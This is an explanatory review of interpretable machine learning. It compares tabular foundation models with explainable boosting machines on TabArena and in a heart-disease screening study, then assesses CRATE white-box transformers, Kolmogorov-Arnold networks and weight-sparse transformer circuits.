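A tabular foundation model is a neural network that developers train once on a very large number of tables. Users then apply it to their own tables without retraining. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes a prominent one, trained entirely on artificial tables. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can generate such tables. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, computes values from it, and picks some of them as columns and one as the outcome. It discards the table if nothing predicts the outcome. During training, the neural network has to predict hidden outcomes in one such table after another.

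A user gives TabPFN-3, a trained network, a table of past cases with known outcomes and the new cases to predict. The network summarises each column, compresses each row into a fixed-length list of numbers, and compares the new rows with the old ones. When it predicts a category, its last step is to take a weighted average of the known outcomes. If three past patients get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third had a heart attack, the predicted probability of a heart attack is 0.7.

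This resembles looking up similar past cases, a method many researchers consider interpretable. But here a network with 53 million parameters computes the weight of each past case. A doctor could find out which past patients counted most, but not what made them similar to the new one.

The artificial tables have a large effect on accuracy. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gained 228 Elo points on TabArena's regression tasks, which involve predicting a number, by improving only the program that generated their training tables.

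### How TabArena works

Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks, and two of them checked the datasets by hand. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, and tables not meant for prediction. The 51 that remained include the home-credit data from the FICO contest and the diabetes data from Breiman's comparison of trees and forests.

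TabArena also excludes 68 otherwise suitable datasets because a random split into training and test rows would have been wrong, for example because the rows are ordered in time. It therefore does not address Cox's worry about prediction under new conditions. A later benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets and includes splits by time and by group. Foundation models lead there too, but the 41 methods that Cheng and colleagues list for it do not include an EBM.

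TabArena addresses Efron's complaint about neglected old methods better than most contests do. It tests each tunable method with its default settings and 200 random alternatives, allowing up to an hour per run. The EBM's developers helped choose the range of settings for their method, and a small share of its runs exceeded the hour without penalty. Several of TabArena's creators had worked on rival methods, including an earlier version of TabPFN, but they published their code and results so others could check them.

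The ranking uses Elo ratings, with datasets in place of chess games. A method beats another if its error on the test rows is lower, and a random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. TabArena also reports "improvability", which measures how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset:

improvability = (method's error − best error) / method's error

For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If a method has an AUC of 0.850 and the best method has 0.881, the first method's improvability is (0.150 − 0.119)/0.150, or about 21%. TabArena averages this figure over all datasets.

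### The gap at launch and in late 2026

The table compares the launch results with an October 2026 ranking that Cheng and colleagues reproduce. Kumo-Tabular ran with its default settings. All the other methods are in their tuned and ensembled versions, which average the predictions of several models fitted with different settings. CatBoost is a black box made of many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

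| Method | Elo, launch | Improvability, launch | Elo, October 2026 | Improvability, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated method | 1,569 (RealMLP, a neural network) | 6.4% | 1,957 (Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model) | 4.4% |
| CatBoost | 1,489 | 7.6% | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,201 | 14.9% | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear models | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |

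The leader's advantage over the EBM grew from 277 Elo points to 703, which raises its expected share of wins from 83% to 98%. Elo ratings depend on the opponents, and improvability rises whenever someone enters a better method, so the EBM's scores can worsen even if the EBM itself does not. Its deficit against CatBoost, the strongest method at launch before ensembling, shrank slightly from 197 points to 146, so the wider gap to the leader is due to foundation models.

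The ranking changed little in the following weeks. According to Angebault and colleagues, a new version of the model LimiX-2 led on 16 November 2026 with about 1,998 points, and Kumo-Tabular had about 1,971.

Overall, the EBM is now ahead of random forests, which Breiman rated as the top predictors, even when the EBM uses its default settings and the forests are tuned and ensembled. In October the forests still led slightly on the 13 regression datasets, scoring 1,183 to the EBM's 1,150, but that gap is well within the margin of error. A readable model can therefore match the best-known example of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though other black-box models are now much stronger.

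### Why a small advantage can produce a large Elo gap

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a large Elo lead can come from differences that few users would notice. Suppose one method has an AUC of 0.901 and another 0.900 on 50 of 51 datasets, and the second method wins on the last one. A record of 50 wins to 1 loss corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(50), or about 680 points, which is nearly as large as the leader's advantage over the EBM.

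A method can also have a lower Elo rating than another despite being far more accurate on average. If it is better by 0.05 on 25 datasets and worse by 0.001 on the other 26, it ends up about 7 Elo points behind.

Improvability shows that the EBM's deficit is not made up of such tiny losses. But it can exaggerate small differences on easy datasets, where raising the AUC from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the error and counts as an improvability of 50%. It also compares each method with the best of 99 entries on each dataset, whose lead may be partly luck. Any such luck makes every method look somewhat worse, including the overall leader, whose improvability of 4.4% would otherwise be nearer zero.

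The two measures also diverge by type of task. In October, the EBM trailed the leader by 1,245 Elo points on regression, with an improvability of 16%. On classification, where the outcome is a category, it trailed by 627 points, with an improvability of 22%. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the errors are in different units, but an Elo gap twice as wide clearly does not mean twice the loss of accuracy.

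### Is an ensemble of EBMs still readable?

Even with default settings, TabArena's EBM is an average of eight EBMs, each fitted to a different seven-eighths of the training rows. The tuned and ensembled version also combines models with different settings.

In regression, averaging several models does little harm to readability. If one model's age curve adds 4 to the prediction at age 72 and another's adds 6, their average adds 5. A program can therefore merge all the models into one EBM with averaged curves. Microsoft's software already merges several fits this way.

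Merging is more awkward when the models predict probabilities. If two models predict 0.9 and 0.5, averaging their predictions gives 0.7, but merging their curves averages the log-odds and gives 0.75. The merged model is readable, but it is not exactly the ensemble that was tested. The models may also use different pairs of columns, and then the merged model has more terms than any of them and takes longer to read.

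This makes little difference, however. The default EBM had a rating of 1,192 in October, only 62 points below the tuned and ensembled version. The accuracy lost by choosing the simpler version is far smaller than the gap between the EBM and the best foundation models.

### A heart-disease study with a margin fixed in advance

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, reached a very different result with one large dataset. In the dataset, a 2022 US telephone survey, 442,067 people said whether they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack, and 5.7% said yes. The researchers used ten kinds of model to predict who had said yes from people's other answers.

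Earlier studies of such surveys had often reported an AUC of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected target leakage, meaning that some columns revealed the outcome the models were supposed to predict. One column recorded a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and another recorded a chest CT scan. People often receive these diagnoses and scans because of a heart attack, so the columns are of little use in screening for undiagnosed disease.

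| Model | AUC, all 39 columns | AUC without the two leaking columns | AUC, 15 columns people can report without a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| CatBoost | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.819 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.819 |

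Removing the two leaking columns lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The difference between the best and worst of the ten models was then 0.0045, less than a tenth of that drop. A researcher who compared a readable model tested without those columns to a published black box tested with them would have wrongly found a large trade-off between readability and accuracy.

The researchers tested whether the EBM was non-inferior to each rival, using a margin of 0.005 in AUC that they had set in advance. Showing non-inferiority requires evidence that any loss is smaller than that margin. An ordinary significance test only checks for a difference between two models, and in a small study it may find none because there is too little data.

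The EBM's AUC was 0.001 lower than TabICL's. If the standard error of that difference were also 0.001, the 90% confidence interval would run from −0.0026 to +0.0006. The EBM would pass because the whole interval lies above −0.005. If the standard error were 0.003, the interval would extend down to −0.0059 and the EBM would fail, even with the same measured difference. The actual test compared the models' predictions for the same people, which reduces the uncertainty, and corrected for making nine comparisons.

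The EBM passed against all nine competing models on every set of columns. Without the leaking columns, eight of the nine also proved equivalent to it, differing by less than 0.005 in either direction. The exception, TabPFN v2, did worse than the EBM, probably because it could use only samples of 10,000 rows at a time. The models' accuracy stayed within 0.002 when the researchers applied them unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. This is a mild test of Cox's worry, since the survey was only a year later and much the same.

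The two foundation models were not the strongest available. In TabArena's October classification ranking, the leader had 1,929 points, TabICL had 1,405, the EBM had 1,302 and TabPFN v2 had 1,279. The study is good evidence that the EBM matched these two models and CatBoost on this survey, but it does not show how the EBM would compare with the 2026 leaders.

### Speed and repair

The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people. TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor and TabPFN v2 took 643. Newer foundation models vary widely in speed. Angebault and colleagues report that the ten best entries on TabArena need between less than 0.1 and more than 8 seconds per 1,000 rows, so scoring the same number of people would take from a few seconds to over ten minutes. But foundation models save the time that other methods spend on training and tuning.

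Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM's curves to correct an unfair result. With one threshold for everybody, the share of past heart attacks that the model detected was on average 12.8 percentage points lower in women than in men. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, presumably because other columns also differ between men and women. Adjusting the starting value for each sex as well reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

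Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, leaving a gap of 1.3 points. This remedy does not require a readable model, and with XGBoost, another tree-based black box, it left a gap of 1.1 points. The EBM's advantage was that the researchers could see how it used sex, including in combination with age, general health and smoking.

### Choosing among readable methods

TabArena's EBM is only one readable method, and another might do better on a particular table. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for yes-or-no classification, on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, led on regression. On classification, the methods' results overlapped, with no stable ranking. Billa and colleagues could predict from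 a dataset's characteristics which method would do best for regression, but not for classification.

Their comparison did not include boosted trees or foundation models, so it cannot show how much accuracy readable models give up. But it does help in interpreting TabArena, where the EBM seems to represent readable methods fairly for regression. For classification, a team that tried several readable methods could probably do somewhat better than the EBM's rating suggests. That would take time, because methods that search for especially short or simple models were much slower to train. Billa and colleagues call this slower training an "interpretability tax".

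They also count k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, as interpretable. Its tuned and ensembled version had only 993 points on TabArena in October. TabPFN-3 also compares new cases with old ones, so its advantage must come largely from its learned measure of similarity, which nobody can read.

### When the gap matters

The lead of foundation models on TabArena is too large and consistent to be an accident of tuning or scoring. But the lead is an average over many tables, and results on a single table can differ greatly from it, as they do on the heart-disease survey. The survey's size does not seem to explain the difference. At launch, foundation models did best on small tables, but by May 2026 Prior Labs reported that the lead of its strongest version was greatest on TabArena's largest tables.

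More likely, the survey answers contain little information beyond what simple models can find. Logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best AUC. Rudin and her colleagues would take such similar scores as a sign of a large Rashomon set.

An EBM is at a disadvantage when the outcome depends on three or more columns in combination, because its terms cover at most two. Angebault and colleagues built an extreme case, in which the outcome depends on whether eight 0-or-1 columns contain an odd or even number of ones. No single column or pair carries any information about the outcome, so an EBM could do no better than chance. Their two models and Xiaomi-TabLDM reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, but Kumo-Tabular, which was near the top of TabArena, reached only 67.4%.

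The practical importance of a gap depends on how it affects decisions. A model with an AUC 0.001 higher gives the sick person the higher risk score in one more of every 1,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy person. With a difference of 0.031, as in the example with an improvability of about 21%, it does so in 31 more. A hospital could reasonably accept the smaller gap in exchange for a model its doctors can check, but the larger gap could mean many missed patients.

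Because a foundation model needs no tuning, a team can easily use one to measure how much accuracy it would give up on its own data by choosing a readable model. If an EBM comes within a margin that the team fixed beforehand, the average gap on TabArena is no reason to reject it. If the EBM falls well short, the team can look for a missing column or a combination of three columns to add to it, then repeat the comparison on fresh data.

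## Two proposed replacements for standard neural-network layers: CRATE and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

People can read an EBM's curves because every column in a table has a name, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, so researchers who want readable image models have tried to redesign the neural network itself. Two of these designs are CRATE (2023) and the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN (2024).

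CRATE and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks both replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard kind of layer. The small network that predicted arrests was an MLP. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, consist mainly of attention and MLPs, and CRATE replaces both. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and an MLP then processes each token separately.

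### The objective behind CRATE

Engineers developed the transformer largely by trial and error. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, instead began with an objective and derived the layers from it. They wanted a network to turn an image's tokens, Z, into a form that maximises

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

The first term estimates how many bits it takes to record N tokens of d numbers each to a precision ε:

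R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

It is large when the tokens point in many different directions, so maximising it stops them from all becoming alike. Rᶜ is the amount of data needed to record the tokens separately within each of several learned groups of directions, called subspaces and written U₁, U₂ and so on. It is small when the tokens fit compactly into these subspaces. The last term counts the nonzero numbers in Z, and λ sets the penalty for each.

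Suppose there are two tokens of two numbers each, the subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes, ε² is 0.5 and λ is 0.1:

| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | Non-zero numbers | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 4.25 | 3.32 | 2 | 0.73 |
| (2.12, 2.12) and (2.12, −2.12) | 4.25 | 3.32 | 4 | 0.53 |
| (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 2.60 | 2.12 | 2 | 0.28 |
| (2.12, 2.12) and (2.12, 2.12) | 2.60 | 3.32 | 4 | −1.12 |

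The best arrangement has one token on each axis. Turning both tokens by 45 degrees only adds a sparsity penalty, while making them identical reduces their diversity. The worst arrangement is two identical tokens between the axes, because they have little diversity and still take up space in both groups.

### How the objective becomes a layer

Each CRATE layer is meant to improve the objective a little, in two steps:

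1. **Compression.** The layer tries to lower Rᶜ by moving the tokens along its gradient, the direction in which it changes fastest. The exact gradient requires an expensive matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues approximated it with (UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)). In words, the layer finds each token's coordinates in subspace k, multiplies the coordinates of every pair of tokens to measure their similarity, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses the weights to average the tokens' coordinates, and adds the average to each token. Standard attention works the same way, except that it uses three separate learned matrices where CRATE uses Uₖ for all three.
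2. **Sparsification.** The layer describes each token as a mixture of patterns from a learned dictionary, D, and sets small amounts to zero. The formula is ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ), where η is a step size and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If D is the identity matrix and ηλ is 0.1, the token (0.9, 0.05, −0.3) becomes (0.8, 0, 0). This step replaces the MLP.

Training adjusts U and D in every layer so that the network labels images correctly. It does not reward the network for improving the objective, so experiments are needed to check whether a trained CRATE follows its derivation.

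### ImageNet results and the scaled version

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared it with vision transformers:

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |

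At about 22 million parameters, CRATE trailed a ViT by 1.6 percentage points, which Yu and colleagues call similar performance. After further training on four smaller image collections, CRATE trailed on three and led slightly on the fourth, a set of flower pictures. But more than tripling CRATE's size added only half a point, and the largest version scored below a ViT with one-thirteenth as many parameters.

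Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, a team that included some of CRATE's designers, traced the problem to the sparsification step. Its dictionary had only as many patterns as a token has numbers, and the MLP it replaced had eight times as many parameters. They made three changes and measured each on a version with 32-pixel patches, which started at 68.5%:

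- They made the dictionary four times as wide and ran two sparsification steps per layer instead of one, which added 5.3 points.
- They used a second, separately learned dictionary to turn the patterns back into tokens, which added 2.0 points.
- They added the result to the old token instead of replacing it, which added 0.7 points.

The new design, CRATE-α, reached 83.2% at Base size and 85.1% at Large size when it used smaller patches and was trained on a larger image collection. In the most closely matched test, CRATE-α-Large scored 84.6% and ViT-Large scored 85.2%, using similar amounts of compute per image.

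The gap was wider on text. CRATE-α with 120 million parameters had a validation loss of 3.14, against 2.85 for OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million. Those losses correspond to an average uncertainty of about 23 equally likely next tokens for CRATE-α and 17 for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues stopped training CRATE-α at 55% of the planned length, so the gap might have narrowed with further training.

The three changes also made CRATE more like the transformer it was meant to explain, whose standard MLP block has a wide matrix, a simple function such as ReLU, a second matrix and a connection that adds the result to the old token. Yang and colleagues maintain that CRATE-α is still mathematically interpretable, and its first dictionary still does the sparsifying that the derivation requires. The second dictionary has no such role in the original derivation, so part of the gain in accuracy came from departing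 from that derivation.

### Whether trained networks follow the objective

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a fault in CRATE's compression step. The derivation approximates the gradient by dropping a term that shrinks the tokens, and what remains increases Rᶜ instead of reducing it.

For example, three tokens whose coordinates in one subspace are 2, 1 and −1 have an Rᶜ of 1.40 bits when all scaling factors are set to 1. A step along the exact gradient shrinks the coordinates to 1.71, 0.86 and −0.86 and lowers Rᶜ to 1.22. The attention-like step instead changes them to 3.87, 2.64 and −1.65 and raises Rᶜ to 2.34. Hu and colleagues saw Rᶜ rise at every layer of a 12-layer network that had random weights and used only the attention-like step.

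They also pointed out that the CRATE people actually train departs from the formula. Its designers had replaced the last matrix in the compression step with a freely learned one because that improved accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained four versions on two standard sets of small images:

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as derived | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Sign reversed, so that the step does lower Rᶜ | 81.5% | 55.1% |
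| Last matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE as released, with a freely learned matrix | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Correcting the sign made the layer follow the objective more closely and improved accuracy over the published formula. But both versions that abandon the derivation did better still. The released CRATE beat the corrected one by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, so the layer that does what its equations are supposed to do was substantially less accurate.

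Measurements of complete, trained networks conflict. Yu and colleagues found that compression and sparsity both improved through most layers of a trained CRATE, and that training strengthened the effect. A textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), repeats this finding. Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective, including the diversity term R(Z). In an untrained network, the objective improved over the first nine layers and then got worse. Training made it worse at almost every layer. Both results could be right, since the two teams measured different quantities on different images. Still, the second result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a trained CRATE works by optimising its objective.

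The objective does seem related to performance. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks in two widths. Among the narrower ones, the objective predicted the gap between training and validation loss better than the other measures they tried, with a rank correlation of 0.445. But adding the objective to the training goal raised the released CRATE's accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

Even if a CRATE followed its derivation perfectly, only its design would be interpretable. We would know that each layer compresses tokens into subspaces, but not what the fifth subspace in layer eight represents, because the matrices that define the subspaces are learned in training, as in any other network. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that what CRATE learns is more orderly than what a ViT learns. They used the networks' internal features to outline objects in photographs without further training, and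 CRATE scored 1.0 out of 100, CRATE-α-Large 1.4 and a ViT 0.4. All three scores are very low, and outlining an object does not explain why the network classified it as it did.

Researchers have steadily built on CRATE. *Towards White-Box Deep Wireless Sensing* (2025) adapts it to radio signals, and *PRISM* (2026) derives another transformer from a related principle. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) removes the sparsification block and lists several other models based on CRATE. These are research designs, and they don't show that developers of large commercial models have adopted CRATE.

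### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: a curve on every connection

Each connection in a KAN applies a learned curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a number as an MLP does, and the units just add up the results. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the curves from splines, short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, so training can adjust one part of a curve without disturbing the rest.

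One of their examples learned to divide two positive numbers. They began with five units between the inputs and the output, and an automatic procedure removed four that contributed little. The remaining network has three curves:

1. The curve on x has the shape of a logarithm. For x = 6 it gives 1.79.
2. The curve on y has the shape of a logarithm turned upside down. For y = 3 it gives −1.10.
3. The unit adds these to get 0.69, and the last curve, an exponential, turns that into 2.

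A single-layer KAN is an additive model, much like an EBM without terms for pairs of columns. Stacking layers lets a KAN represent more functions, such as x/y = exp(log x − log y), which anyone who knows logarithms can recognise. But the curves in later layers act on sums that may not correspond to any familiar quantity.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks take their name from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It shows that any function of several variables that is continuous on a bounded range can be built from functions of one variable and addition. Those one-variable functions may be so jagged that no computer could learn them, and Tomaso Poggio and a colleague argued in 1989 that the theorem was irrelevant to neural networks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's adviser Max Tegmark knew of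 Poggio's criticism and at first expected another dead end. Liu and colleagues got around the problem by using more layers than the theorem does and betting that most functions in science are smooth.

### The original claims

Liu and colleagues tested KANs mainly on mathematical functions and small scientific problems. On 15 special functions, KANs had lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On one differential equation, a KAN was 100 times as accurate as an MLP with 100 times as many parameters. On 27 textbook physics formulas, however, KANs and MLPs did about equally well. KANs took about ten times as long to train. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an equation whose solution is a neat formula may favour KANs.

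The best-known result for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) came from predicting a property of knots called the signature from 17 other measurements. Google DeepMind's MLP, with about 300,000 parameters, was right 78.0% of the time, while a KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6%. Soon afterwards, a laboratory at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reached 80%, as Liu and colleagues report in a later version of their paper. DeepMind had never tried to make its network small, so most of the KAN's apparent advantage came from a poor comparison, a problem Efron had warned about in 2001.

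The knot result also shows the limits of interpreting a model to learn about the world. DeepMind's analysis identified one component of a quantity called the meridional translation as the most important input, but in the KAN the other component was most important. This may be a case of Breiman's Rashomon effect.

KANs can also turn their curves into formulas. In one test the data came from a model of electrons in a material, where the true boundary between mobile and trapped electrons is

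αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

The KAN's formula was 99.0% accurate:

1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0

A physicist who suspected that the small terms were noise could delete them and get close to the right law, but the data alone would not show which terms to delete. Liu and colleagues illustrated the process with a hypothetical student, but they already knew the answers, so their example doesn't show that someone who didn't know them could do the same. They report that their search for unknown relations among knots found nothing new.

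### Early enthusiasm and criticism

Liu and colleagues released the KAN paper on 30 April 2024. In an early version of the abstract, they claimed without qualification that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability. In slides for a talk, they asked whether the theorem offered "An Alternative to today's AI."

Other programmers quickly built on KANs, and by July 2024 there were at least 14 follow-up designs, 11 of them code repositories (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024, *KAN or MLP*). People had put KANs into image classifiers, medical imaging systems and 3D scene reconstruction programs, and replaced the splines with wavelets and several kinds of polynomial.

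KANs also drew criticism quickly. A commenter in an online discussion, *kan kolmogorov arnold networks*, linked to a review by Vikas Dhiman and argued that a KAN is just an MLP with splines as its activation functions, the nonlinear functions that produce each unit's output. On this view, the theorem has almost no role in the design. Liu and colleagues also describe KANs as combinations of splines and MLPs, so the dispute is partly about how much credit the combination deserves.

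### A matched comparison

Comparing the two designs by number of units is misleading, because each KAN connection needs several parameters. With typical settings, a layer that joins ten inputs to ten outputs has 1,110 parameters in a KAN and 110 in an MLP. Yu, Yu and Wang therefore compared networks with equal numbers of parameters, and then networks that needed equal amounts of arithmetic:

| Task | Datasets | Result |
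|---|---|---|
| General prediction, such as income | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, 1 about equal |
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1, the other unclear |
| Formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
| Formulas, equal arithmetic | 8 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

Results on the text dataset were unclear. KANs seemed better when both networks had the same number of parameters, but MLPs seemed better when both used the same amount of computation. The formulas used in the comparison came from the original KAN paper, so they were not a neutral choice.

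Yu, Yu and Wang then gave MLPs spline activation functions. The modified MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas, which supports the critics' view that the splines are what matters. The splines barely helped on images.

Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN on five peaks of a curve, one after another, and it still fit the earlier peaks at the end, while an MLP no longer did. Yu, Yu and Wang also tested this with handwritten digits, training first on 0 to 2, then on 3 to 5 and finally on 6 to 9. Afterwards, the KANs classified none of the digits from the first two groups correctly, while an MLP of the same size still classified 74% of the first group and 65% of the second correctly. Changing one part of a spline leaves the rest unchanged, but different digits use many of the same pixels and therefore many of the same parts of the splines.

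The comparison has weaknesses. The networks were small, and most trained for only 20 passes through the data. Yu, Yu and Wang also recorded the best test score each network reached during training, which overstates the performance of both designs. On some tasks the MLPs had normalisation layers, which keep numbers in a convenient range, and the KANs did not, though Yu, Yu and Wang tried wider spline ranges to compensate. These choices could change a close result, but probably not the MLPs' lead on all eight image datasets.

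The tests did not measure readability, which is the main reason to prefer a KAN. But it would be hard to argue that a KAN is readable on most of these tasks. For example, a KAN for classifying handwritten digits with 784 inputs (one per pixel), 16 middle units and ten outputs has 12,704 curves. Each curve is easy to look at, but together they are as hard to follow as an ordinary network.

### Later tests and present use

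In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues limit the claim of superiority to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted a version of the paper by then. Other researchers have continued to compare KANs with MLPs, with mixed results.

*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate than MLPs on 9 of 12 classification datasets, nearly the reverse of what Yu, Yu and Wang had found on similar tasks. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found the MLP slightly but consistently more accurate at predicting air flow. But the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster, so a KAN need not be slow if a small one is accurate enough.

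*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. It uses networks to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings did. When the MLP had a better activation function and a tuned learning rate, the difference was below 0.0001, and which design did better depended on whether both were given the same number of passes through the data or the same training time. Most of the KAN's lead therefore came from the MLP's default settings. The study still recommends KANs as the safer default on this problem because they more often reached a good solution in a given number of passes.

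Most current uses of KANs are in science and engineering. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews applications to satellite traffic, the behaviour of sand under load and the properties of battery electrolytes. *SW-KAN* (2026) describes both networks that solve equations for the deformation of solids and a second version of KANs with units that multiply. Researchers have also tried KANs in finance (*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, 2026) and reinforcement learning (*KAN-Dreamer*, 2025). *KAA* (2025), which uses KANs to analyse networks of linked data, warns that good performance in practical applications can be hard to achieve.

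The amount of code released in the first three months was thus a fair sign that many people would keep experimenting with KANs, but it didn't reliably indicate where KANs would work. Most of the early repositories that Yu, Yu and Wang cite were for images, where KANs then did worse in every matched test. KANs have lasted mainly for small problems with smooth functions, where Liu and colleagues first tested them, and even there a well-tuned MLP often comes close.

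## Language models with almost all connections removed

CRATE and KANs change what a network's layers compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept the standard transformer design but forced almost all of its weights to be zero. They report that they could then work out how the models performed a few simple tasks. The models need far more computation to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability.

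### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and most units respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer has only two units to record what kind of symbol it has just read:

| Symbol | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
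| Quotation mark | 1 | 0 |
| Opening bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Digit | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can distinguish the three by combining both units, but a person who sees −0.5 in unit 1 cannot tell whether the symbol was a bracket or a digit. Real networks mix far more concepts across thousands of units.

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that a network with many more units, each with only a few connections, would mix concepts less. Spreading one concept over many units uses up connections, which are scarce in such a network.

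### Training and pruning

After each training step, the program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the limit is two weights, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and −0.7 becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. Training starts with a dense network, and the limit is usually tightened over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

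Gao and colleagues trained the models only on Python code, and most had eight layers. They also gave the models one dense part, a table of how likely each token (a word, symbol or fragment) is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode these frequencies.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to follow a variable with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the program defined it as a set or a string.

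For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. Their pruning method works as follows:

1. It gives every node a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input.
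2. It leaves the weights alone and trains the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on.
3. It looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Averaged across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged the full model's performance, so the model needed those nodes.

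The researchers retuned the pruning for each combination of model and task, which made the comparison fair in that respect. But their main measure of circuit size was the number of edges, which favors models with few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on three English-language tasks and counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller.

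### Closing a string

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also end with one, and the model handles this in three steps:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to opening quotation marks. The first is positive for both kinds. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head finds the opening mark. It multiplies a number from the last token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key, and gives more weight to tokens with higher products. The keys come from the first neuron. With made-up values, a query of 3 and keys of 2 for the opening mark and 0 for two other tokens give products of 6, 0 and 0, so the opening mark gets 99.5% of the weight.
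3. The head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

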